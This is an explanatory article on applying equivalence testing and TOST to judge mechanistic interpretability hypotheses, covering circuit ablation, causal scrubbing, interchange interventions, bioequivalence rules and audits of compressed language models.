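# Equivalence testing as a standard for accepting mechanistic hypotheses about AI models

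## What a mechanistic hypothesis claims and how it is judged now

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. It usually produces mechanistic hypotheses, which are claims about which internal parts of a network produce some behaviour, and how. Researchers usually check a hypothesis by stripping the network down to the parts they think matter and seeing whether it still behaves as it did. Its behaviour always changes somewhat, so someone has to decide how close is close enough, and interpretability has no agreed rule for that. Equivalence testing, which comes from statistics and medicine, is used for the same kind of comparison. It shows that two things differ by less than an amount that matters, and drug regulators rely on it when deciding whether to approve a generic copy of an existing drug.

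Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: decomposing it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. If validation fails, the researcher goes back and improves the decomposition or the description. This requires a way to tell when validation has failed.

### Circuits and ablation

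Researchers often treat a neural network as a graph. The nodes are pieces of the computation, and the edges run from each piece to the later pieces that use its output. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that the researcher claims carries out some task.

One much-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier words in a text to later ones. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model finishes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task is called indirect object identification because the right next word, "Mary", is the indirect object.

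They scored the model by its logit difference. A language model gives every candidate next word a number, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" measures how strongly the model prefers the right name. Across 100,000 sentences, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56, or odds of roughly 35 to 1 for Mary over John. The right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. Researchers still use the task, though not always with the same scoring or prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent for the same model.

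The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed has 26 attention heads. Some of them detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this at the end of the sentence to steer attention away from "John", and a last group, the name mover heads, copies the name that remains. The hypothesis covers only attention heads, and none of the experiments altered the MLP layers, the network's other main components.

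To test such a circuit, researchers have to switch off everything outside it. They do this by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) with something else. There is more than one way to choose the replacement.

- Zero ablation puts in zero.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average over some reference set of inputs.
- Resampling ablation puts in the component's value on another input, picked at random.

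Suppose an attention head outputs 4, 6 and 5 on three sentences. On the first sentence, zero ablation replaces the 4 with 0, mean ablation replaces it with the average, 5, and resampling replaces it with the output from one of the other sentences, 6 or 5.

Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a kind of constant, so they used mean ablation instead. Averaging over ordinary task sentences would have preserved the useful information that some name occurs twice, because that is true of every such sentence. They therefore averaged over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, none repeated.

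The reduced model is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the original model's behaviour. Here the original scored 3.56 and the reduced model scored 0.46 lower, so Wang and colleagues reported that it achieved 87 percent of the original's performance.

They also tested a naive circuit that left out several groups of heads, including the backup heads that take over when the name movers are disabled. It differed from the original model by only 0.1, which made it slightly better on faithfulness than the fuller circuit.

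If a network runs two copies of a mechanism and either one suffices, a hypothesis that includes only one copy is perfectly faithful but leaves out the other. Wang and colleagues therefore also test for completeness, which requires the scores of the circuit C and the full model M to stay close whenever the same set of heads K is removed from both. They could not try every K, because the number of subsets grows exponentially. The differences were small for random subsets and for whole groups of heads. But when they searched head by head for the worst K, they found a difference of 3.09, nearly as large as the whole effect under study. They wrote that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests", although they had not set a threshold for passing.

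### Causal scrubbing

The organisation behind the circuit paper also produced a stricter and more general procedure. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which appeared in 2022, turns a hypothesis into a set of permitted swaps and then makes as many of them as it can at once. It goes like this:

1. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a simpler graph. Alongside the network's own graph G there is an interpretation I, whose nodes compute things a person can understand, and a map c from the nodes of I to nodes of G. Any node of G that c leaves out is unimportant under the hypothesis.
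2. This fixes which activations are interchangeable. If two inputs give a node of I the same value, then swapping the matching activations in G should do no harm. Activations of unimportant nodes should be swappable with anything.
3. A program draws a reference input and works backwards from the output. At each important node it picks a random input that agrees with the current one on the value in I, and then does the same for the nodes that feed it. The unimportant nodes feeding a given node take their activations from one further random input.
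4. The program runs the network on this patchwork, scores the output against the right answer for the reference input, and averages over many draws. The researcher compares that average with the original model's.

Redwood Research gives a toy case in which the input is three numbers. Under the hypothesis, node A represents whether the first number exceeds 3, node B whether the second does, and node D whether at least one of them does, while the third number and node C play no part. Take (5, 6, 7) as the reference input. D should be in the same state on (8, 0, 4), so that input can replace the reference. On (8, 0, 4), A should be "yes" and B should be "no". The test can therefore take A's activation from (4, 1, 9), B's from (9, 2, 2), and C's from any input. If the hypothesis is right, D will be in the same state as before, even though the computation no longer uses (5, 6, 7).

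All the swaps are resampling ablations because calling a component unimportant normally means that it carries no information relevant to the task. Setting the component to zero or to its mean tests a different claim, about a slightly different network. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a network in which module M3 takes over whenever module M2 is inactive. Zeroing M2 barely changes performance, so M2 appears unimportant. Replacing M2's activation with one from another input lowers performance, because the network still uses M2's output, which is now wrong. A similar problem occurs in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the name mover heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because the backup heads took over.

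Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses balances. They scored each hypothesis by the share of performance it recovered, where 100 percent is the original model's loss (its average penalty for wrong predictions) and 0 is the loss with randomly shuffled labels. The basic hypothesis was that three heads pass the decisive information to the output. A version that added detail about how two of those heads get their information scored 88 percent. A version with detail about the third head instead scored 84 percent, and one with both scored 72 percent. The team called the claims "reasonably, but not completely, accurate". In a second study, which examined heads that continue repeated sequences in text, the first hypothesis recovered 35 percent and a version with several extra pathways recovered 86 percent.

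The parentheses numbers imply that a pass mark would favour vague hypotheses if it ignored how specific they are. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more chances to lose points. At the other extreme, the trivial hypothesis that every detail of the network matters permits no swaps and scores 100 percent.

Variengien, a co-author of the circuit paper, later applied two versions of causal scrubbing to the same proposed indirect object circuit in the same model. The first left a logit difference of 1.854, about 50 percent of the original. The second was more restrictive, keeping only direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, and left 0.831, or 22 percent. Variengien attributed the drop from 87 percent in the earlier check to resampling, which does more damage than mean ablation, and to the fact that scrubbing tests individual paths through the network instead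 of whole heads.

### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. A researcher can also make a swap that should change the behaviour, and check that it changes as predicted. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) builds a general theory around this operation, called the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a base input, but fixes some internal activations to the values they take on a different, source input. The researcher then makes the corresponding change to the proposed algorithm and compares the two outputs.

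Their worked example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes Y1, whether the first pair matches, and Y2, whether the second pair matches, then checks whether Y1 equals Y2. The hypothesis assigns Y1 to four neurons in a network's first hidden layer and Y2 to the next four. Suppose the base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Y1 is True and Y2 is False, so the answer is False. Suppose the source input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, for which Y2 is True. Replacing the base's Y2 with the source's changes the algorithm's answer to True. If the hypothesis is right, copying the values of the four Y2 neurons from the source run into the base run should change the network's answer to True as well.

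Interchange intervention accuracy is the probability that the network and the algorithm give the same output after such a swap, when the swap is drawn from a distribution P. Geiger and colleagues built one network by hand to implement the algorithm, and its output matched the algorithm's on all of the more than half a million permitted swaps.

Trained networks rarely fit a hypothesis perfectly, and a middling score is hard to interpret. Suppose, in an example not taken from the paper, that the network solves the task perfectly but the researcher has assigned Y2 to four neurons that do nothing. Copying their values from source to base never changes the network's answer, while the algorithm's answer changes only when base and source differ on Y2. With shapes drawn at random from three kinds, a pair matches one time in three, so base and source agree on Y2 in 5 cases out of 9, and this worthless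 hypothesis scores 56 percent.

### What an acceptance rule has to settle

None of these researchers said in advance what score would lead them to reject their hypothesis. Wang and colleagues required differences to be "small" but gave no figure. Geiger and colleagues call an algorithm an "η-approximate abstraction" of the network if its score exceeds η, but they don't fix a value for η, and any algorithm qualifies if η is set low enough. Redwood Research allowed only swaps that the hypothesis makes exactly equivalent, yet was willing to accept hypotheses that lost some performance, and it acknowledged that this was inconsistent. A few months later, one of the authors wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", adding that something like 95 percent would have made "basically correct" an intuitively appealing verdict. That figure, given after the results were known,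 is the closest any of this work comes to a threshold.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* calls the percentage "not very meaningful as a fraction" and uses it to compare hypotheses, with scores nearer 100 indicating a better fit. Choosing between two hypotheses may require only this comparison, not a verdict on either, but a ranking doesn't help someone who has a single hypothesis and must decide whether to rely on it. The same Redwood Research author preferred to judge explanations by their use, for instance in producing inputs that fool the model. Usefulness also comes in degrees, so it doesn't settle that decision either.

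A rule for that decision must assign the burden of proof. The maker of a generic drug must show that it matches the original. In interpretability, researchers often accept a circuit until someone finds a serious discrepancy. This can let errors through. In the completeness check on the indirect object circuit, the circuit looked complete until the researchers searched harder. Researchers also have an incentive to avoid tests that their explanations might fail. A Redwood Research author suggested that few people adopted causal scrubbing partly because it makes their explanations look bad. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* presents formal statistical tests for circuits, but such tests also have to place the burden of proof on one side.

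The rule must also specify the quantity on which the original and reduced models are compared, called the endpoint in clinical trials. The faithfulness score above subtracts one average from another, so a reduced model that overshot by 2 on half the sentences and undershot by 2 on the rest would get a perfect score despite being wrong about every sentence.

The result of a test also depends on the choice of inputs and internal changes. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers typically find and analyse circuits on one narrow prompt format, so it is unclear whether the model uses the same parts on other formats. Small changes to the prompt can matter a good deal. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions Mary a second time, GPT-2 small's own logit difference fell to 1.23, and some heads in the circuit showed an attention pattern that was absent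 on the original test sentences. The intervention distribution, which is the rule for sampling the internal changes, also matters, and Variengien's results give some idea of how much.

Finally, the tolerance, or margin, is the largest difference that still counts as negligible. Taken at face value, the gaps in the indirect object study are 0.46 for the full circuit and 0.1 for the naive one. Both circuits pass with a margin of 0.5, only the naive circuit passes with 0.3, and neither passes with 0.05.

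## How an equivalence test works

The gaps of 0.46 and 0.1 are estimates from a sample of sentences, and another sample would have given slightly different ones. A gap might therefore fall below the margin by chance. An acceptance rule has to account for this, and the ordinary significance test, which most researchers try first, is badly suited to doing so.

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis of no difference and yields a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis were true. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a difference. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) points out that a p-value above 0.05 is consistent both with the two models being alike and with the experiment being too small to tell them apart. Researchers who treat a non-significant result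 as evidence that the models are alike are therefore more likely to reach that conclusion if they collect less data, and with few enough inputs almost any circuit would pass.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

An equivalence test assumes at the start that the original and reduced models differ by at least a margin m, whereas a standard significance test assumes that they don't differ. If Δ is the true average difference between the models on the chosen endpoint, the null hypothesis is |Δ| ≥ m. The researcher has to produce evidence against this hypothesis, so an experiment that is too small or noisy to do so fails the test.

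The standard procedure is TOST, short for two one-sided tests. It splits the null hypothesis into Δ ≥ m and Δ ≤ −m and tests each half separately. Write d for the observed average difference and SE for its standard error, the typical size of its sampling error. If the individual differences on n inputs have standard deviation s, then SE = s/√n. The two test statistics are

- (d − m)/SE, which is strongly negative when d lies well below m, and
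- (d + m)/SE, which is strongly positive when d lies well above −m.

The researcher rejects Δ ≥ m if the first statistic is below −t, and rejects Δ ≤ −m if the second is above t. The cutoff t depends on α, the error rate the researcher will tolerate. For α = 0.05 and a large sample, t is about 1.645. The researcher concludes equivalence only if they reject both hypotheses.

The two tests don't need a stricter cutoff than α, because both must succeed before equivalence is declared. A stricter cutoff is needed when a single success is enough, since each test then adds another chance of a false positive. Suppose the true difference Δ is m or more. A false verdict of equivalence requires rejecting Δ ≥ m, which happens with probability at most α. It also requires rejecting Δ ≤ −m, which can only make the error rarer. The same argument works if Δ is −m or less. Since Δ can't be in both ranges,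 the overall error rate never exceeds α.

The procedure is easier to read as a check on a confidence interval. The first test rejects when d + t·SE < m, and the second when d − t·SE > −m. Both reject exactly when the whole interval from d − t·SE to d + t·SE lies between −m and m. With α = 0.05, this is the 90 percent confidence interval, because it leaves out 5 percent at each end. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give the proof and recommend reporting the interval next to the margin. Readers who would have chosen another margin can then compare the interval with it.

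### The same gap at three sample sizes

In an invented example, a researcher measures the loss of the original and the reduced model on each input and subtracts one from the other. The differences average 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the margin is 0.05. These values stay fixed while the number of inputs varies.

| Inputs | Standard error | p-value for a difference | 90% interval | Difference shown? | Equivalence shown? |
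|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.50 | −0.029 to 0.069 | No | No |
| 400 | 0.015 | 0.18 | −0.005 to 0.045 | No | Yes |
| 2,500 | 0.006 | 0.0009 | 0.010 to 0.030 | Yes | Yes |

With 100 inputs, the data are compatible with both no difference and a difference larger than the margin. A researcher relying on non-significance would have accepted the hypothesis without real evidence. With 400 inputs, the confidence interval fits within the margin.

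With 2,500 inputs, the difference between the models is statistically significant, but the models also pass the equivalence test. Both results can hold because the significance test compares the difference with zero, while TOST compares it with 0.05, so a real difference can be too small to matter. Most mechanistic hypotheses can be expected to do no better than this. They leave something out, so the reduced model will differ at least slightly from the original, and a large enough sample will reveal the difference. A rule that rejected a hypothesis for any significant difference would, given enough data, reject nearly all of them.

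The 90 percent interval is a convention, and some regulators are stricter. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires the 95 percent interval to lie inside the margin, which lowers the error rate from 5 to 2.5 percent. The choice of interval can change the result. With 300 inputs in the example above, the upper end of the 90 percent interval is 0.0485, which passes, and the upper end of the 95 percent interval is 0.054, which fails. Public consultation on the guideline ended on 31 May 2026, and the agency still listed it as a draft in August.

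EMA distinguishes equivalence from non-inferiority, which depends on only one side of the interval. A company might want to show that a new drug is not unacceptably worse than an existing one, or that it doesn't raise the risk of a side effect too much. The new drug would still pass if it were far better. In the loss example, a non-inferiority test would drop the lower limit and require only d + t·SE < m.

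The two-sided test is usually the right one for a mechanistic hypothesis. If ablating everything outside a circuit makes the model much better at its task, the reduced model would pass a one-sided test for non-inferiority, but it doesn't behave like the original, so the hypothesis is missing something. Knopov and Shvai chose a two-sided margin for a similar reason when they compared two ways of training a model. They wanted to know whether the methods were interchangeable, and a large advantage for either would have meant that they weren't. A one-sided test makes more sense for some safety claims, such as that a modified model refuses harmful requests almost as often as before, or more often.

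### Bioequivalence and the rule that TOST replaced

TOST comes from the testing of generic drugs. In a typical bioequivalence study, volunteers take the generic and the original on separate occasions, and researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to judge such studies by the power approach. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. A generic passed if the study found no significant difference and had at least 80 percent power to detect a difference of 20 percent.

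The power requirement prevents the crudest abuse, which is to run a tiny study and report no difference. But Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the FDA, argued in a 1987 paper that the rule was still unsound. He compared the power approach with TOST and argued for using TOST instead.

The loss example shows the flaw in the power approach when 0.05 replaces the 20 percent difference. With 400 inputs, the study has about 92 percent power to detect a difference of 0.05, and the observed gap of 0.02 is not significant, so the reduced model passes. With 2,500 inputs, the same gap is significant, so the model fails even though there is now better evidence that the gap is small. As a study becomes more precise, the largest observed gap that can pass grows under TOST but shrinks under the power approach.

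The power approach is also too lenient with smaller samples. With about 283 inputs, a study has 80 percent power to detect a difference of 0.05, so a reduced model whose true difference is 0.05 passes 20 percent of the time. Under TOST, it would pass at most 5 percent of the time.

Regulators eventually adopted TOST. They now usually require the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average exposure to the original's to lie between 80 and 125 percent. These limits are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, where ratios become differences. The natural logarithm of 0.80 is −0.223 and that of 1.25 is +0.223. If the generic delivers 80 percent as much as the original, the original delivers 125 percent as much as the generic, so the result doesn't depend on which drug is the reference.

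The whole interval has to fit within the limits, so the observed ratio must be well inside them. A generic with a ratio of 1.10 and an interval from 0.96 to 1.26 fails. The rule applies to averages, so it doesn't establish whether each patient could switch safely. Statisticians study that question as individual bioequivalence.

### How many inputs the test needs

A researcher can calculate in advance whether a test has a reasonable chance of passing. Suppose the true difference is zero. The test passes when d lands between −(m − t·SE) and m − t·SE. For a large sample the probability of that is 2Φ(m/SE − z₁₋α) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z₁₋α is the large-sample cutoff, 1.645 for α = 0.05. Setting this equal to the desired power P and solving for n gives

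n = s² (z₁₋α + z₍₁₊P₎/₂)² / m².

For 80 percent power, the second z is 1.282 and the formula gives about 8.56 × (s/m)², which is 309 inputs in the loss example. With 100 inputs, even a perfect reduced model would have only a few percent chance of passing.

Halving the margin quadruples the required sample, because the formula divides by the square of the margin. The formula also assumes a true difference of exactly zero, which is optimistic for a mechanistic hypothesis. If the true difference is 0.02, it is only 0.03 from the nearer margin, and the test needs about 619 inputs to reach 80 percent power. The number of inputs needed grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin.

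This version of the formula is for paired data, where both models run on the same inputs. If each model ran on a separate set of inputs, the variation between easy and hard inputs would no longer cancel out, and the sample would usually have to be much larger.

What n counts also matters. Knopov and Shvai derived their formula to find out how many times to train a model. It has an extra factor of 2 because it is for unpaired groups. Their motivating case compared two methods of training an image classifier, with two runs each. The score was AUROC, which measures how well the classifier separates familiar from unfamiliar images (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The methods scored within 0.006 of each other, yet TOST with a margin of 0.01 gave a p-value of 0.33. Given how much the runs varied, two runs per method had about a 3 percent chance of showing equivalence. An 80 percent chance would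 have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

A bigger test set would not have helped much, because it reduces the noise in each run's score but not the variation between runs. In simulations with large variation between runs, a common kind of 95 percent interval that resamples only the test images contained the true difference about 53 percent of the time, regardless of the number of runs. The figure of 12 is uncertain because it is based on the variance of only four runs. Knopov and Shvai give an approximate 95 percent range for it of 4 to 3,542.

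A mechanistic hypothesis normally concerns one trained network, so researchers can reasonably count inputs as observations. If the hypothesis is that a certain kind of training reliably produces a certain circuit, they have to count networks instead. Inputs may also not be independent. Krishnamachari warns against treating a million data packets from one simulation run as a million independent observations. The 100,000 sentences in the indirect object study share 15 templates, so they amount to far fewer independent observations if the hypothesis is meant to hold for other phrasings.

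### An audit of compressed language models

Among studies that use TOST, those on compressed models may come closest to testing a circuit. Developers compress a language model to make it cheaper to run, either by storing its weights less precisely or by removing some of them, and often say that quality has barely changed. As with a circuit, the claim is that an altered network behaves like the original, and researchers can check it by running both on the same inputs.

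*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited such claims. Before the analysis, Singh fixed a margin of 2 percentage points of accuracy, a rule against treating a failure to find a difference as equivalence, and rules for collecting claims from research papers, official model pages and software vendors' documentation. Singh collected 17 claims, of which 16 met the criteria.

None of the 16 sources stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible". The other six gave a number, but it was a result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model recovered. None released the item-by-item answers for the relevant tasks, so outsiders couldn't run a paired test.

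To judge whether the evaluations had been large enough, Singh needed to know how much the difference between the two models varied from item to item. When each answer is either right or wrong, the difference on one item is −1, 0 or +1. If the true average difference is zero, the variance of these differences equals the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right. Singh estimated this share from public records of 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task.

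On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the typical disagreement was 14 percent, which requires 2,164 items by Singh's formula. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was 4.8 percent, which requires 749 items. GPQA is the harder test, but the models disagreed less on it. Treating the two models' answers as independent samples would have raised the number of items required for MMLU to 7,727.

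These sample sizes give about 60 percent power, not the 80 percent that Singh intended. The formula uses a z of 0.84, where Knopov and Shvai have 1.28. The larger value is needed because, when the true difference is zero, the test can fail at either equivalence bound. Reaching 80 percent power takes about 39 percent more items, or roughly 3,000 for MMLU and 1,040 for GPQA.

Sample size was not the main problem. Five of the 16 claims gave too little information to assess or used a score that didn't fit the method. Ten of the other 11 came from evaluations large enough for a margin of 2 points, even after the correction. The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, a widely used compression method. Its evaluation had 1,838 items, and Singh's formula required 2,010. Singh called this borderline because the requirement fell to 1,364 under a lower plausible estimate of disagreement. The corrected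 formula raises that lower figure to about 1,890, so the evaluation falls short either way. Still, most of these developers could have stated a margin and run the test with almost no extra work.

In the public records, TOST showed equivalence at the 2-point margin in only 121 of the 1,707 comparisons, while an ordinary test found a significant difference in 390. Neither test was conclusive in 1,207 comparisons, or 71 percent, as in the invented example with 100 inputs. Singh's counts imply that 11 comparisons were both significantly different and equivalent, as in the example with 2,500 inputs.

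In 145 comparisons, the compressed model's accuracy was identical to the original's, but in 128 of these the two models got different items right. TOST applied to average accuracy can't detect these differences, however large the sample.

Singh also compared GPTQ with a rival method, AWQ. Both need a small sample of text to calibrate the compression, and Singh repeated the process with five different samples. In five of the eight combinations of model and task, the choice of sample changed which method scored higher. In one of them, the methods differed by 0.58 points on average but disagreed on 17.7 percent of 1,000 maths problems. By Singh's formula, showing equivalence in that case would have required 2,730 problems.

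### Margins taken from the data

At one stage, Singh set the margin for each claim to the largest difference its source had reported. This raised the number of undersized evaluations from one to five. Singh later withdrew the analysis because measuring a difference doesn't amount to deciding that it is tolerable.

The distinction matters because every study passes at some margin. The interval fits inside (−m, m) whenever m exceeds |d| + t·SE, so a researcher can always calculate the smallest margin at which the study would have passed. In the loss example, that margin is 0.069 with 100 inputs, 0.045 with 400 and 0.030 with 2,500. The researcher with 100 inputs could therefore claim equivalence "within 0.07" without making an arithmetic error.

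Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal activations of eight language models and asked the models whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 paired trials, their answers separated real alterations from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.5007. To avoid leaving the choice of margin to the researcher, Ferrara reported the tightest margin the data supported, which was under 0.15 percentage points from chance. This bound is so tight that almost any margin set beforehand would have led to the same verdict.

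*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examines what happens when a newer version replaces a language model that scores research proposals. One question was whether the old and new versions would agree more if both received the same background facts. The facts narrowed the gap by an estimated 0.06 standard deviations, and the data ruled out an effect of 0.143 or more. The gaps were only about 0.3 standard deviations, so the facts could still account for nearly half of a gap. Zhang and Yang call such figures "exclusion bounds" and say they are not declarations of equivalence, because nobody had decided beforehand that an effect of that size would be negligible.

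EMA strongly discourages companies from setting or changing a margin after the fact, since it is hard to show convincingly that the data didn't influence the choice. It also wants the verdict to be based on the margin in the trial plan, not on whatever the observed interval excludes. A bound is still worth publishing, because a reader who needs the loss to stay within 0.1 can use the result from 100 inputs. But a bound can't serve as an acceptance rule, because no hypothesis would fail.

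## Two tests of circuits that place the burden of proof differently

Two statistical methods for judging circuits resemble equivalence testing, but only one puts the burden of proof on the circuit. The other, which is the one introduced as an equivalence test, passes a circuit unless the data show that it is wrong.

### Passing by default

That test comes from *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024). They reason that if a circuit is as good as the full model, each should outscore the other about half the time. For each prompt they subtract the model's score from the circuit's and call the result Δ. Their null hypothesis is

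|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε,

with ε set to 0.1. In words, the circuit outscores the model on between 40 and 60 percent of prompts. If the observed share of wins is too far from one half to be a plausible accident, they reject this hypothesis and conclude that the circuit and the model are not equivalent. Otherwise the circuit passes.

The p-value is the probability of getting a number of wins at least as far from half the prompts as the number observed, assuming the circuit's true chance of winning is 0.6, the edge of the permitted range. For a circuit that wins on 3 prompts out of 10, this is the probability of 0 to 3 wins or 7 to 10 wins, which is 0.44. This is far above 0.05, so the circuit passes. With only 5 prompts, it would pass even if it lost every time (p = 0.09). With 100 prompts and the same 30 percent win rate, the p-value drops to about 0.025 and the circuit fails.

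TOST with the same margin would not accept 3 wins in 10. It would not accept 5 in 10 either, because with so few prompts the confidence interval would be much wider than the range from 40 to 60 percent. If the true win rate is exactly one half, the standard deviation of each yes-or-no outcome is 0.5, and the sample-size formula gives roughly 214 prompts for 80 percent power.

In this test, a Type II error (failing to reject a false null hypothesis) means passing a bad circuit, which is the mistake an acceptance rule most needs to prevent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often this happens. They draw a formal conclusion only when they reject the null hypothesis, but they also write that passing gives "strong evidence that the circuit aligns with the idealized criteria", which is true only if the sample was large enough for the test to detect a bad circuit.

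They tried the test on six circuits. Two are synthetic. For each, a compiler called Tracr turned a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known. Researchers found the other four in trained models. Two of these are in GPT-2 small. One is the indirect object circuit, and the other completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The remaining two, from much smaller transformers, are the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

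| Circuit | Share of prompts on which it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (two circuits) | Always tied | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 0.03 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | 0.24 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 0.07 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 0.10 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

According to the paper's caption for these results, a tick marks a rejected null hypothesis, which would mean that the synthetic circuits failed every test. But they are described as passing in the text, so a tick must mark a null hypothesis that was not rejected. The NeurIPS version has the same caption.

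All four discovered circuits failed the equivalence test, and these failures are convincing because the test is lenient. That leniency could still have changed the result. With 25 prompts, a win rate of 24 percent gives a p-value of 0.07, so the indirect object circuit would have passed.

The win rate is also a poor endpoint because it ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that always scores 0.001 below the model has a win rate of zero, so it fails given enough prompts. But a circuit with large errors passes if it scores above the model on half the prompts.

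The test doesn't work when a circuit and the full model always tie exactly. The two synthetic circuits always score the same as the full model, so Δ is never above zero and their win rate is 0, as far from one half as possible. Applied literally, the formula would reject the only two circuits known to be right. Shi and colleagues recognise this problem and count these circuits as equivalent by design.

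The independence and minimality tests also take as their null hypothesis that the circuit meets the criterion. For independence, Shi and colleagues remove the circuit and run the rest of the model. Their null hypothesis is that the remainder's score on a prompt is statistically independent of the full model's score, as it should be if the circuit contained everything the model uses for the task. The indirect object and docstring circuits failed with p-values of 0.01, and the induction circuit passed with 0.67. But the induction data consist of only 40 stretches of text, so the small sample may partly explain the pass.

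For minimality, they remove each edge in turn and measure how much the score changes. They compare this with the effect of removing an edge added to the circuit at random, which they assume is useless. The null hypothesis is that the real edge has a larger effect than 90 percent of the random ones. If they reject this for any edge, after correcting for the number of edges, the circuit isn't minimal. They could remove about 20 percent of the indirect object circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. It's unclear whether the docstring circuit is minimal, since they call it minimal in the main text but not in an appendix.

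### Beating random circuits

Shi and colleagues describe these three tests as idealised and add two flexible ones, in which the burden of proof falls on the circuit. In the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than a random circuit at most 90 percent of the time. They draw 100 random circuits, so the circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of them to pass at the 5 percent level.

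Researchers can make the test harder by using larger random circuits. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90 percent of the full model's size. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits 30 percent of the model's size. These results rule out the possibility that the circuits are arbitrary pieces of the network. They don't show that a circuit matches the model, just as beating a placebo doesn't show that a new drug is as good as the standard one. The full model still outperformed the indirect object circuit on three quarters of the prompts.

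The blog post *Interpretability As A Science* reaches a similar comparison from a different starting point. Its null hypothesis is that replacing part of a network with the function it supposedly computes changes the loss, and the alternative is that the loss stays the same. This puts the burden of proof in the right place but sets no margin for how much the losses may differ. No finite sample can show that two losses are exactly equal, so no proposed function could pass. The post concedes that exact equality is unlikely and suggests also substituting many other functions to see whether the proposed one stands out. This again tests whether the match is unusually close rather than whether it is close enough.

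The other flexible test, partial necessity, compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. Shi and colleagues also found that, when activations from altered prompts replaced those of the removed parts, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the indirect object or greater-than circuit. They concluded that this kind of damage is not enough to judge a circuit by.

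### Certifying a threshold

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) places the burden of proof on the researcher making the claim. The researcher states a threshold, such as 90 percent fidelity, and certifies the claim only if a lower confidence bound reaches it before the budget runs out. With too little data, the claim is therefore not certified, whereas it would pass the equivalence test of Shi and colleagues.

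The method applies to any experiment that produces a score between 0 and 1. The researcher declares a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, then repeatedly draws one of each and computes the score. The claim is about the average score over those two distributions. Limits on the score are necessary because a very rare but enormous value could otherwise change the average, and no finite sample would rule that out.

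One kind of score measures how much the original network and its proposed simplification disagree when both undergo matching interventions. Fidelity is 1 minus the average disagreement. If disagreement is 1 when the outputs differ and 0 when they match, fidelity is the interchange intervention accuracy of Geiger and colleagues.

The other kind measures recovery. The researcher takes a normal prompt and a corrupted one, runs the corrupted prompt, and copies in the activations of the proposed circuit from the normal run. If g is the behaviour of interest, such as the logit difference, then

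recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_normal − g_corrupted).

A value of 0 means that the copied activations restored nothing, and 1 means that they restored everything. Asiaee clips the ratio, so values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1.

Clipping can hide a real discrepancy. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a set of 189 attention heads that performed its task better alone than the intact model did. An experiment with such overshoots would get a perfect clipped recovery score. A recovery certificate is therefore closer to a non-inferiority test than to an equivalence test. Fidelity avoids this problem because it counts a difference in either direction as disagreement.

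### Looking at the results early

Researchers usually check their results after a few hundred trials and stop if the answer looks clear, instead of fixing the number of trials in advance. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this, because each check is another opportunity to stop on a result that is due to chance. With five equally spaced checks, a test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent has an actual error rate of about 14 percent.

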